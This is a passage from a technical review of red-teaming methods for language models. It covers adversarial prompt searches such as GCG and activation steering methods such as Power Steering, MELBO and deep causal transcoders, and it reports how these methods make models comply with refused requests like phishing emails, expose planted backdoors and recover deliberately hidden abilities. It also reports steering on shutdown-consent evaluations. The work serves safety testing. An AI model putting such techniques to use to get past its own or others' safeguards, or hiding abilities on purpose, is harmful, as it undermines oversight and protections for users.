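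Improving the prompt is worthwhile when failures are rare enough. Finding one failure takes 1/p answers on average, where p is the elicitation probability. At p = 0.01 that is 100 answers, which take about as much compute as one GCG step, so sampling alone makes more sense. At p = 0.000001 it is a million answers. If 250 steps raise p to 0.001, the steps take as much compute as 23,000 answers, and finding a failure then takes another 1,000 answers on average. The total is about one-fortieth of the compute needed for sampling alone. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so it makes sense to sample a few hundred answers first and search only if they are all safe.

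The study also compared the prompts from each stage of the search with the initial prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, the rewriting method PAIR consistently improved the prompts. Much of the other methods' success seems to have come from repeated attempts. GCG worked mainly by reducing refusals, and the answers that weren't refusals became no more harmful. So it is unclear how much GCG would help find failures that involve no refusal, such as an assistant misleading a user without being asked to.

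One of the study's experiments replaced the usual target-phrase score with one that makes no reference to harm and rewards prompts for making the answer's first word as unpredictable as possible. After five steps and 50 answers, the new score exposed failures on 64% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46% for the usual score. It did slightly worse than the usual score on a model with a stronger defense. Like growth maximization, this approach uses the judge only after the search, but it maximizes the unpredictability of the first word rather than the change in later activations.

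### When every success looks alike

Maximizing the average score doesn't reward a search for finding more than one kind of failure. If three very different prompts succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, an investigator gets the highest average by always writing the first. Huang and colleagues' investigators usually settled on a single pattern. On the abandoned-answer task, one such pattern worked 51.6% of the time.

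One remedy is to change the investigator's training goal. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains it to write each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's score. In the example, it would write the three prompts 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2% of the time.

Li and colleagues instead train several investigators in sequence and penalize each for writing prompts that the earlier ones would have written. In one experiment, the first investigator mostly asked the model to repeat the target text. The penalty pushed later investigators toward other strategies, such as opening with a summary that leads into the text. For harmful requests, the later investigators succeeded on 80% to 88%, compared with 98% for the first. The combined set kept the 98% success rate and had an entropy (a measure of variety) of 2.08, compared with 0.30 for the first alone.

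Evolutionary searches often use an archive. In MAP-Elites, which *DéjàQ* (2026) uses to generate practice problems for language models, the archive is a grid whose cells represent different kinds of item. The algorithm picks an item from the archive, changes it and finds the cell where the new version belongs. It keeps the new version if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring item. A high-scoring item therefore can't displace a weaker one of a different kind. Rainbow Teaming (2024) applies this idea to adversarial prompts.

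A tester has to choose the grid's categories in advance, and prompts in different cells may still exploit the same weakness. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed grid by grouping prompts according to their text. But differences in text can also be superficial. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that investigators could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies.

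Another idea is to keep retraining the target against the prompts found so far, so that they stop working. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), this delayed the narrowing, but by the 24th round the searches with and without retraining had converged. Starting several searches from different places is simpler. Huang and colleagues found that investigators trained on different single examples settled on different patterns, though some rarely worked on other examples.

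### From the worst input to the worst plausible input

Unrestricted search often finds prompts that no ordinary user would send. GCG, for instance, often produces gibberish. Such prompts matter if attackers might use them, but they are weak evidence about the failures ordinary users would encounter.

The usual remedy is a likelihood penalty. Let π(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x. Instead of maximizing p(x), the search maximizes

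log p(x) + λ log π(x),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The next table applies this to three invented prompts, using logarithms to base 10.

| Prompt | p(x) | π(x) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.99 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | **0.0** | −4.0 | −40.0 |
| Elaborate story | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | −0.3 | **−1.8** | −15.3 |
| Ordinary question | 0.001 | 10⁻⁹ | −3.0 | −3.9 | **−12.0** |

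With no penalty, the search picks the gibberish because it fails most reliably. With a weak penalty it picks the story, and with a penalty of λ = 1 it picks the ordinary question. At λ = 1 the search maximizes π(x)p(x), which is the prompt's contribution to the overall failure rate, the sum of π(x)p(x) over all prompts. It therefore finds the input that will cause the most failures in use, rather than the one that fails most reliably.

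The penalty works like the initial norm in weather forecasting, which treats a perturbation as large if it would take an unlikely error to produce it. A tester can also set a hard limit on how improbable a prompt can be and find the worst prompt within that limit, similar to how the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP) method limits the size of a perturbation.

Li and colleagues combine a likelihood penalty with a reward for variety. Their ideal investigator would write prompt x with a probability proportional to

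[P(o | x) × π(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁),

where o is the target answer, β₂ does the job of λ and a larger β₁ gives more variety. If both are 1, Bayes' rule makes this the probability that the prompt was x, given that the answer was o. In their experiment with ordinary web text, they set β₂ to 0.1 and β₁ to 0.6, which puts much more weight on producing the answer than on plausibility.

Nobody knows π(x) exactly, so Li and colleagues use the probability that a language model assigns to the text as a rough substitute. Every additional word lowers this probability, so the penalty favors short prompts. A model trained on web pages may also give inaccurate probabilities for what people type into a chatbot. Even for a common question, any exact wording is extremely unlikely.

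Searching for kinds of prompt avoids this last problem. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search over categories described in words, such as queries in Chinese about family roles. If one query in 100,000 belongs to a category and the model fails on 30% of such queries, a service that receives a billion queries a day will produce about 3,000 of these failures daily.

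The researchers used 1.4 million real user queries to train one model to propose categories and another to write queries within a category. One of their search methods applies reinforcement learning only to the category model, so the training can't push the query writer toward strange wording. The other method keeps the five highest-scoring queries, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests new queries that share some of those features. This second method tends to settle quickly near its starting point, so each run consists of 15 separate searches.

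They compared both methods with random sampling of categories, allowing 102,400 queries per run. For the principle that an assistant should not advocate AI supremacy, the worst category random sampling found for GPT-4.1 Mini had an average badness score of 1.5, while reinforcement learning reached 10.9 and the other method 10.1. For illegal activity, the scores were −1.6, 2.4 and 2.1, in the same order. Both methods also beat random sampling on the other models and principles tested. The scores are in arbitrary units and can't be converted into failure rates.

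In this comparison, the searches could also choose categories in which the user asks for bad behavior. In separate runs, Rahn and colleagues gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked for it too openly, and the searches still found failures. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested felonies when asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal. Llama-3.1-8B frequently predicted that AI would dominate humanity when asked about the distant future. These examples show that ordinary-looking queries can cause failures, but the comparison with random sampling doesn't measure how much search helps to find such queries.

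In *WeirdChat*, a catalog from Transluce, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) collected over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior in six open models from other developers. They used one method that gradually evolves prompts towards a behavior and another that generates and tests prompts in large numbers. Many of the prompts look ordinary. One model made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning grout, and another switched to Russian when asked in English about an ethical dilemma. After finding each pattern, they sampled many new answers to measure how often the behavior occurred. The rates ranged from about 1% of answers to nearly all of them.

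### What a success rate under search means

Published success rates often measure different things. Li and colleagues count the goals for which at least one of 25 prompts worked, while Huang and colleagues count the test cases that worked. Both rates also depend on how long the search ran and how the investigator was trained.

None of these rates measures how often a model will fail in use, because that also depends on how often people send such prompts. A pattern that succeeds 51.6% of the time will cause only about one failure in two million conversations if one user in a million writes that way. Resampling, as in *WeirdChat*, gives a better estimate of how often a prompt fails but not of how often people send it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce makes the same point and suggests measuring behaviors on real user data or building realistic simulated users.

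Search also makes the judge's mistakes more common in the results. In a random sample, false alarms appear at their usual rate, but a search moves towards anything that scores well, including safe answers that the judge wrongly flags. An early judge for *WeirdChat* labelled advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the answers that the search found, revised the judge's instructions where its labels differed from theirs, and repeated this until the two sets of labels matched consistently.

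An adversarial search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Unlike a random sample with no failures, it puts no upper limit on the failure rate, because it may have looked only in the wrong places. Huang and colleagues also tested an investigator that had learned from 140,000 past conversations but got no feedback during the test. It never got any of the five models to ignore a user's preference, although the existing benchmark did so in 40% of its cases with two of those models.

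Whether the search finds failures can also depend on the investigator's training data. Li and colleagues tested prompts developed against Llama-3.1-8B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts succeeded on 26% of harmful requests when the investigator's first training stage used real conversations, which may include attacks that people had devised, and on none when it used synthetic conversations.

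## How are the fastest-growing directions inside a language model computed?

The calculation of the fastest-growing directions closely follows the one weather forecasters use, with the network's layers in place of time. Unlike an adversarial search, it doesn't need a score for the failure.

| Weather forecast | Language model |
|---|---|
| Initial state of the atmosphere | Activations at an early layer, the source |
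| State two days later | Activations at a later layer, the target |
| Linearized forecast model | Jacobian J from source to target |
| Adjoint model | Backpropagation |
| Fastest-growing errors | Leading right singular vectors of J |

"Right" singular vectors are the input directions, and "left" singular vectors are the output directions they produce. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute gradients when training neural networks. The problem is far smaller than in weather forecasting, since Qwen3-14B has 5,120 activations per token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer, while ECMWF's model has about a billion variables. A tester could compute J in full, though repeating this for every prompt and pair of layers would take a lot of computation.

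The correspondence between forecast models and language models is imperfect because a forecast model applies the same equations at every time step, while each layer of a network has its own weights. In Qwen3-8B, on a prompt that the model normally refuses, the leading vector at layer 14 was almost the same whether the target was layer 19 or layer 27 (cosine similarity 0.96, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). But vectors that overcame the refusal from different source layers pointed in different directions, so a direction computed at one layer may be useless at another.

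Text is also discrete, so growth between layers doesn't measure how far two answers diverge. J describes a single pass through the layers, which ends in probabilities for the next token. The software then draws one token and feeds it back in. A small change in activations shifts the probabilities smoothly, but the text stays the same until the software draws a different token, after which the rest of the answer can change completely.

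A deeper problem is that researchers have no agreed distribution of plausible perturbations. Forecasters can base theirs on the measurement error in a forecast's initial state, but a network's activations contain no such error.

### Power Steering

Ayyub and Strand compute the leading singular vectors by power iteration, the same repeated multiplication by JᵀJ that forecasters use. Backpropagation gives Jᵀu for any vector u at the target layer. To get Jv without writing down J, they use the identity

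(Jᵀu) · v = u · (Jv).

The gradient of the right-hand side with respect to u is Jv, so differentiating the left-hand side gives Jv too. The procedure is:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1 at the source layer.
2. Run the model on the prompt and record the activations at the target layer.
3. Backpropagate a placeholder vector u to get a formula for Jᵀu.
4. Differentiate (Jᵀu) · v with respect to u, which gives Jv.
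5. Backpropagate Jv, which gives JᵀJv.
6. Rescale the result to length 1 and repeat from step 2.

To find several vectors at once, the tester starts with a set of perpendicular vectors and makes them perpendicular again after every round. Otherwise they would all drift toward the leading vector, as bred vectors do. A small final calculation separates any vectors that are still mixed. About five rounds of three passes each are enough, for a total of about 15 passes per pair of layers. For one prompt, finding 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors.

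Accuracy depends on how different the growth factors are. Each round multiplies the unwanted part along the second vector, relative to the part along the first, by the square of the second growth factor divided by the first. If the second vector grows half as fast as the first, five rounds reduce the unwanted part to about a thousandth of its original share, but if it grows 95% as fast, 60% remains. In the Qwen models, the growth factors were nearly equal beyond about the fifth vector, so the later vectors were noisy mixtures. Including a few extra vectors in the calculation improves accuracy.

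### Perturbations of a fixed size

Power Steering finds the best direction for an infinitesimal perturbation and then applies a large one. Mack's 2024 method, known as MELBO (for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors"), optimizes at the size the tester will use. It adds the same vector θ at every token of the prompt and maximizes

Σₜ |Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)|², subject to |θ| = R,

where Zₜ(θ) is the target layer's activation vector at token t. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 favors vectors that have a large effect on a few tokens over those that have a small effect on many.

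This is almost the same problem as finding the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation in forecasting, with R as the size limit. Mack solves it with a similar step-by-step search, which starts from a random vector and can take 100 to 1,000 steps. Different starting points can give different vectors, which helps a tester who wants variety. Mack also requires each new vector to be perpendicular to those already found.

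The tester has to find R by trial and error. If R is too small, the answer doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts Mack tried, some value in between gave fluent answers that were clearly different from the usual one.

Perpendicular inputs can still have similar effects. Singular vectors avoid this problem to first order, because

(Jvᵢ) · (Jvⱼ) = vᵢᵀJᵀJvⱼ = 0

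for any two different ones, so their effects at the target layer are perpendicular too. MELBO requires only the inputs to be perpendicular. Two of its vectors for the same prompt changed the target layer in similar ways, with a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. A tester could use up many vectors on variations of one change.

It is unclear whether MELBO is worth the extra computation. Mack initially thought it was, after finding that the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix did nothing interesting at any size for one prompt on the small model Qwen-1.8B. At θ = 0, that matrix is 2JᵀJ, so its leading eigenvectors are the leading right singular vectors of J. Ayyub and Strand later compared MELBO with Power Steering on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations for risks from advanced AI. The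 two methods gave similar results when measured by the probabilities of the first answer token, but MELBO did modestly better when a language model judged complete answers. This comparison is stronger evidence than Mack's informal check on one prompt, though the two tests also used different models.

### Directions that overlap

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, but the directions a network uses may not be. Suppose a push produces two perpendicular outputs, A and B, equal to its components along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) respectively. The leading singular vector is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between those two directions, and it produces 0.89 of each output. The second is (0.45, −0.89), which produces 0.45 of A and −0.45 of B. A tester who tried only these singular vectors would never observe A or B alone.

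Mack and Turner's deep causal transcoders (2024) are designed to separate such directions. The idea is to approximate everything between the source and target layers by a much simpler network. If Δ(Rv) is the average change at the target layer when the tester adds a vector of length R in direction v, the approximation is

Δ(Rv) ≈ α₁f(v₁ · v)u₁ + α₂f(v₂ · v)u₂ + …

Each vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is the change it causes, and αᵢ is the strength of the effect. With f(x) = x and perpendicular directions, the fit is the singular value decomposition of J. With the same f but directions that need not be perpendicular, many sets of directions fit J equally well. A curved function such as f(x) = eˣ − 1 narrows the choice, because the fit must also match how the response curves as the perturbation grows.

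To fit the curved version, Mack and Turner usually start with 512 directions. In each round they make the directions perpendicular to one another, measure the change uᵢ that each direction vᵢ causes at size R, and replace vᵢ with the gradient of the change along uᵢ. For a linear network, this would be the same as power iteration on many vectors. The final directions can overlap because the last replacement comes after the last perpendicular step. Ten rounds are usually enough. With 512 directions, that takes 5,120 backward passes, more than the 4,096 needed to compute J in full for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat.

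No theorem guarantees that the curved version recovers the network's true directions. But in an experiment on getting a model to comply with harmful requests, the curved version's best vector worked better than the best singular vector. A rough approximation of J based on random projections also worked better than the exact J, which is further evidence that forcing directions to be perpendicular makes the results worse.

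Mack and Turner choose R so that the response departs from a straight line by a set amount. The same setting worked for several models with about 7 billion parameters, but it produced vectors that were too short for one model with extra safety training, so Mack and Turner had to quadruple their length.

### Why random vectors do so little

Mack also tried random vectors of the same length as the MELBO vectors. Most of them changed only the wording of the usual answer or had no effect on it. Mack found no length at which random vectors gave fluent answers with a different meaning. This was an impression from reading the answers, without a systematic count.

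*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) compared two ways of changing a model's activations on 72 altered prompts where the model had failed. Moving the activations at one layer halfway toward those from the unaltered prompt fixed 51.4% of the failures, while random vectors of the same length fixed 2.8%. Direction clearly matters, but the researchers chose theirs using the unaltered prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether maximizing growth would find it.

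One proposed explanation is that trained networks damp most small disturbances. As a tester pushes an activation further from its normal value, the later layers barely respond at first and then change suddenly. *Interim research report* measured these flat stretches in GPT-2 in 2024, and *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 post, investigates where in the network they arise.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's activations to another's, just after the first layer. The output changed little until the path crossed a boundary, and then it changed sharply. A path typically crossed only one such boundary, although hundreds or thousands of individual units in the network switched on or off along the way. Untrained networks had no stable regions where the output barely changed, so networks learn this damping during training. The boundaries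 became sharper with more training and in larger models.

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) instead rotates the activation toward a chosen direction, keeping its length constant. It perturbs layer 2 and measures the response at the second-to-last layer, because plateaus are more pronounced with more layers in between.

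Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, suggest that a model's layers move disturbed activations back toward regions, called basins, that produce coherent text. They found separate basins along directions that correspond to particular features. When they steered a model from one language to another, adjusting the steering strength to move activations from basin to basin worked better than using a fixed strength.

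Plateaus are a problem for any method based on J, because J measures the slope at the starting point but not the distance to the plateau's edge. Suppose one direction produces a change of 0.5 per unit at every size, while another produces 0.1 per unit up to size 3 and then jumps to a total change of 10. J ranks the first direction higher, but at size 4 the second produces five times as much change. MELBO with R = 4 could find the second direction, though the weak slope on the plateau might lead its search elsewhere. Plateaus could also explain Mack's disappointing result with eigenvectors. Power Steering may have done better because it works best on prompts where the model could easily give either of two responses, such as complying or refusing. Those prompts may already be close to an edge.

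Some of the apparent advantage over random vectors may also come from a poor choice of random vector. *Interim research report* originally found that pushing an activation toward another real activation affected the output more than pushing it in a random direction, but a note added later attributes much of that difference to the baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a better baseline of random directions that reflect how real activations vary together. The directions found by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for identifying a network's features, had a larger or smaller effect than this baseline depending on the type of autoencoder. Mack's random vectors were also a weak baseline, because they were the equivalent of random noise in a weather model.

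### How much of a random vector reaches the output?

As in the toy system with 5,120 input directions, a random vector has little effect if only a few directions have large growth factors, because only a small part of the vector lies along them.

*JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures this in image generators, which turn random noise into a picture. It perturbs the noise along fast-growing directions to get more varied pictures from the same prompt. The table compares a random vector with the same vector after one multiplication by J or by JᵀJ, with all vectors scaled to the same length.

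| Perturbation | Share of squared length in top four directions (FLUX.1-schnell) | Predicted change, FLUX.1-schnell | Predicted change, SD3.5-Large-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.006% | 1 | 1 |
| After multiplying by J | 7.2% | 31 | 103 |
| After multiplying by JᵀJ | 91.5% | 198 | 322 |

A single multiplication by JᵀJ takes about as long as four ordinary passes through the network and increases the predicted change by a factor of about 200 to 300. The finished pictures agree with these linear predictions in that random perturbations added almost no variety. Fast-growing perturbations added variety but somewhat lowered quality. In sets of 16 pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, the effective number of different pictures rose from 3.2 to 4.4, while a score that predicts human preferences fell from 29.7 to 26.9.

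*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) estimates that 94% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B have no effect on the output. These figures are unreliable because they come from counting the directions in which activations vary noticeably across 200 prompts, and perturbing a direction in which activations rarely vary could still have a large effect. If each prompt contributed one activation vector, 200 prompts could span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so at least 95% would have looked empty in any model of that width. The percentages also don't match the counts, since 57 active directions out of 4,096 would leave 98.6% inactive.

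Their measurements also show that random vectors can have substantial effects. They added a random vector, perpendicular to a steering vector and equally long, and measured the change in the model's raw scores for the next token. The change was 85% to 105% as large as the one from the steering vector in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as large in Llama. In a separate test, small random additions made little difference to traits such as formality and politeness, so a judge looking for one trait could miss most of a random vector's effect on the output.

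*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence because it uses J to calculate how strongly each direction affects the next-token probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, the effect was concentrated in the equivalent of 2% to 17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the share was below 0.2%, or about eight of 4,096 directions. The approximation for these two models kept only 50 directions, so it could not have given a share above 1.2%.

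### Which norm?

As in forecasting, the tester has to choose how to measure the size of both the perturbation and the change it produces. Power Steering and MELBO measure the change by its ordinary length at the target layer, but a large change there may have little effect on the output. In Power Steering's map of Qwen3-8B, a lower-ranked singular vector sometimes changed the output probabilities the most.

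The alternative in *FishBack* measures the change in the probabilities themselves. For a small perturbation δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new next-token distributions, a standard measure of how different they are, is approximately

½ δᵀJᵀHJδ.

Here J gives the change at the final layer, and H, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much that change alters the next-token probabilities. For a perturbation of given length, the leading eigenvector of JᵀHJ is the direction that changes those probabilities most. Wang and colleagues instead use the matrix to make a chosen grammatical change, such as "run" to "runs", while affecting other predictions as little as possible. When they measured perturbations by ordinary length rather than with the matrix, the typical side effects were 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B.

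The Fisher norm can underrate directions that make rare failures more likely. If a harmful token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the KL divergence is about 0.00009. A shift between two harmless words from 50–50 to 51–49 gives about twice that, 0.0002. A direction that makes a failure a hundred times more likely could therefore rank below one that slightly changes the choice of words.

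The initial norm is harder to choose. Zhang and colleagues could justify theirs because the noise that starts an image has a known distribution. In FLUX.1-schnell, the noise has 65,536 independent components, so its length is nearly always within a few units of 256. They limit the perturbation's length to 26, which increases the length of the noise by less than two standard deviations.

Language models have no such reference. Power Steering first used a fixed perturbation length of 10, which made the text incoherent when applied at early layers and had too little effect at late ones. The outputs of one component of each layer had lengths of about 5–15 at early layers and 100–700 at late ones. Setting the perturbation length to 0.35 times the typical activation length at each layer worked better. This sets a sensible size for each layer but still treats every direction within a layer as equally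 plausible.

Readers of Mack's post suggested measuring a perturbation's length relative to the covariance of real activations, so that a perturbation counts as large if activations vary little in that direction. Forecasters recommend a similar norm that describes errors, but there are no such errors here, so this norm describes how activations differ between prompts. A perturbation that is small by this measure may still be unreachable, because a combination of activations can fit the overall statistics even if no text produces it.

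### Which sign?

If v is a singular vector, so is −v, with the same growth. The calculation doesn't distinguish between them, but one might make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request and the other less likely. The map of Qwen3-8B used only one sign of each vector, so it may have missed some changes in behavior. Testing both signs doubles the number of answers a tester has to generate and judge, but finding the directions takes no extra computation.

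MELBO doesn't have this ambiguity, because θ and −θ usually have effects of different sizes at a realistic scale. The exponential version of the deep causal transcoder also distinguishes them, since eˣ − 1 is 6.4 for a push of 2 and −0.86 for a push of −2.

### Breeding

The version of *JIVE* that needs less compute works much like breeding. It runs the image generator with and without a small perturbation, subtracts the predicted pictures, rescales the difference and uses it as the next perturbation. Both methods multiply by J alone, so they tend toward the leading eigenvector instead of the leading singular vector. Zhang and colleagues found that these vectors nearly coincide in generators that take many steps but are less closely aligned in faster ones.

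This works because the predicted picture and the starting noise have the same format and play similar roles. In a language model, a difference at a late layer has the right number of entries to be added at an early layer, but the two layers may use different directions for the same thing. Power Steering therefore multiplies the difference by Jᵀ, which converts it back into an early-layer direction.

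Breeding over generated text would treat each word as a step in time. The tester would perturb the activations, let the perturbed and unperturbed runs write for a while, subtract one run's activations from the other's, shrink the difference and continue. Power Steering and MELBO instead measure growth between layers on a fixed prompt. The subtraction would make sense only while the two runs had written the same words. Once they differ, the fiftieth word of one answer no longer corresponds to the fiftieth word of the other, and the tester can't shrink the difference between two words to a tenth of its size. The tester could force both runs to write the same words, but that would remove the main way a small difference becomes a large one.

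## Do the fastest-growing directions lead to misbehavior?

The fastest-growing directions often lead a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In small models, they have also exposed planted backdoors and hidden abilities. On most other prompts, they have mainly changed the style of the answer.

### Refused requests

Mack computed 32 perpendicular MELBO vectors using a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most of the vectors changed only the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, and two weakened refusal more generally. Those last two also worked in longer conversations about other weapons, although the model kept drifting into fiction or simulation and Mack had to remind it to be realistic. Subtracting them instead of adding them made the model refuse some harmless requests.

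Mack and Turner's deep causal transcoder had a much higher yield. They fitted it to eight harmful requests and got 512 vectors for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, at least 240 of which appeared to make the model comply. They ranked the vectors by how much more likely each one made "Sure" than "Sorry" as the first word of the answer. But the vectors produced far fewer than 240 different failures, since the answers were slight variations on one compliant style. The vectors were also similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.36 (ignoring sign), compared with about 0.01 for random vectors of the same width.

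The transcoder also worked on a version of Mistral-7B whose safety training scrambles its activations on harmful requests, so that it writes gibberish. The best vector got harmful answers to 62% of test requests, while the defense's developers had reported 6.2% for their own adversarial attack on the activations. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since Mack and Turner tried several layers, picked the best of 512 vectors and quadrupled its length.

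With Power Steering, the leading singular vector from each of six layers of Qwen3-8B made the model write the phishing email it normally refuses to write. Several lower-ranked vectors did too, and with some of them the model added a note that the email was for educational use. Ayyub and Strand found that vectors from this one prompt also overcame refusal for some other kinds of harmful request, but not all.

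Safety refusals may be an unusually easy target. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that several distinct directions work about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusals in more general contexts. A method that easily overcomes safety refusals may therefore do much worse on other behaviors.

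Random vectors can also overcome refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added 1,000 random vectors to the middle layer of several models and tested the models on 100 harmful requests that the unmodified versions always refused. The table compares their results with those of the growth-based methods.

| Vectors | Model | Share that led to compliance |
|---|---|---|
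| MELBO, one request | Qwen-14B-Chat | 6% (2 of 32) |
| Deep causal transcoder | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 47% (240 of 512) |
| Random | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% |
| Random | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8% |

If random vectors succeed 4.6% of the time, there is a 44% chance that at least two of 32 would succeed, so MELBO's count alone is weak evidence that growth helps. The transcoder's 47% is much harder to explain by chance. But the rows differ in model, requests, judge and vector length. The random vectors were 50% to 75% as long as a typical activation, compared with 35% in the better-scaled version of Power Steering. Mack's random vectors, which were only as long as the MELBO ones, had little effect. Growth-based vectors probably don't need to be as long as random ones, but a proper test would compare both kinds at several lengths in the same model.

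Random vectors also become more useful when a tester can select among them. Korznikov and colleagues combined 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with a single request it would otherwise refuse. The combination substantially increased compliance with requests they had not used in the selection. This method requires no gradients, so a tester who already has a judge for the failure could try it before computing any Jacobians.

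### Backdoors and hidden abilities

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Mack trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems step by step, except that one trigger made them say they loved cheese and another made them repeat a statement of hatred. Mack then computed 100 MELBO vectors from one arithmetic problem with neither trigger. In both versions, at least one vector was associated with either backdoor. Most of the others produced noisier versions of the usual arithmetic.

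This is better evidence for growth maximization than the refusal results, because the search used neither the triggers nor a description of the behaviors. A tester who read all 100 answers would have noticed something wrong. But Mack had planted the backdoors and tuned the search settings by hand, and someone who didn't know what was hidden might have chosen different settings.

A third, subtler backdoor made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when triggered and reach a wrong answer. Mack tried many settings but never found a vector that exposed it. This may be because the search rewards the total change in activations, and switching from arithmetic to cheese changes them far more than using the wrong operation does. A model that inserted small security flaws into code would probably be hard to catch for the same reason.

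Mack and Turner also tried to recover an ability that training had hidden. The model, based on Deepseek-Math-7B, solved 65% of a set of mathematics problems when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the model imitated a much weaker one and solved 3%. They fitted a transcoder to eight problems without the password, used 32 more to choose the best vector, and tested it on another 100. Accuracy rose to 23%, recovering about a third of what was lost without the password. This gain is enough to show that the model had a hidden ability, but not how large that ability was.

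Power Steering produced a larger gain in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without chat training. The examples in the prompt gave answers without working, and the model copied this pattern and got about 6% of the problems right. A vector from layer 7 raised accuracy to 90% by making the model write out the steps. The model could already multiply with 97.5% accuracy when asked directly, so the vector changed how it used an existing ability.

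The best vector came from a search over all 378 pairs of layers, which selected vectors by the number of correct answers. It was not the leading vector for its pair. It also helped with related problems, such as three-variable ones, but accuracy on hard word problems fell from 79% to 68%, perhaps because the vector's length had been tuned for the original format.

### Questions about shutdown and other risks

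Ayyub and Strand tested behaviors beyond refusal with seven evaluations for advanced AI risks. These consist of written questions, such as whether the model consents to an update that changes what it is rewarded for. They compared two growth-based methods, Power Steering and MELBO, with contrastive steering, the usual way of making a steering vector, which subtracts a model's activations on examples of one behavior from its activations on examples of the opposite behavior. They report that both growth-based methods changed the answers more than contrastive steering did and produced vectors that transferred better from one evaluation to another.

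This is surprising, because contrastive steering uses examples of the behavior and the other two methods do not. But in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-14B on accepting correction and shutdown, the growth-based methods had some advantage, because each produced 12 vectors from one prompt and the best was identified using the evaluation questions themselves. For Power Steering, the best vector was one of the lowest-ranked of the 12. Contrastive steering used 150 prompts to make a single vector.

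Every method shifted the typical answer but failed on many questions. At large strengths, the growth-based vectors also increased how often the model failed to choose an answer, which contrastive steering never did.

A few sensitive directions affect what a model chooses when asked about shutdown, but the results don't show how it would behave if someone actually tried to shut it down.

### Decision forks

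Power Steering worked best on prompts where the model could easily have responded in either of two ways, which Ayyub and Strand call **decision forks**. Harmful requests are an example, because a chat model has learned both to be helpful and to refuse. On stories, role-play and programming tasks, most vectors changed only tone or formatting. Occasionally a vector had an unexpected effect, such as one ranked eleventh that sometimes made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a lighthouse keeper.

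A simple calculation shows why balance matters. Suppose a model complies with probability p and otherwise refuses, and a push along some direction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of complying, log(p/(1 − p)). A small push changes p by about that amount times p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one-half. The table shows the effect of a push that adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Probability of complying | After the push | Sensitivity, p(1 − p) |
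|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |

The direction is the same in every row, but its growth, measured by the change in p, is 2,500 times smaller in the last row than in the first. It might well be the leading singular vector in the first row, but dozens of directions that affect wording or layout could rank above it in the last.

A direction's growth rate is most informative when the model is already close to misbehaving, but many failures are rare because the model is far from it on most prompts. A tester could address this by choosing prompts that create a conflict, such as between helpfulness and safety, but that requires some idea of what the failure might be.

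The text of an answer doesn't show how close a model is to a fork. Qwen3-8B's refusal to write the phishing email looked firm, yet many vectors overturned it. The fork explanation also came from looking at which prompts had worked, so a stronger test would first estimate the elicitation probability of many prompts and then check whether the leading vectors change behavior most often where the two options are nearly balanced.

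The lack of a fork doesn't easily explain why Mack's early test of a linearized version found nothing, since that test also used a refused request. The size of the search may matter more. Mack tried only a few directions in a small model, whereas Power Steering searched every pair of layers in a newer and larger one. The failed test shows that the leading directions are not always useful, even on a prompt where the model has two clear options.

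### Small changes that matter

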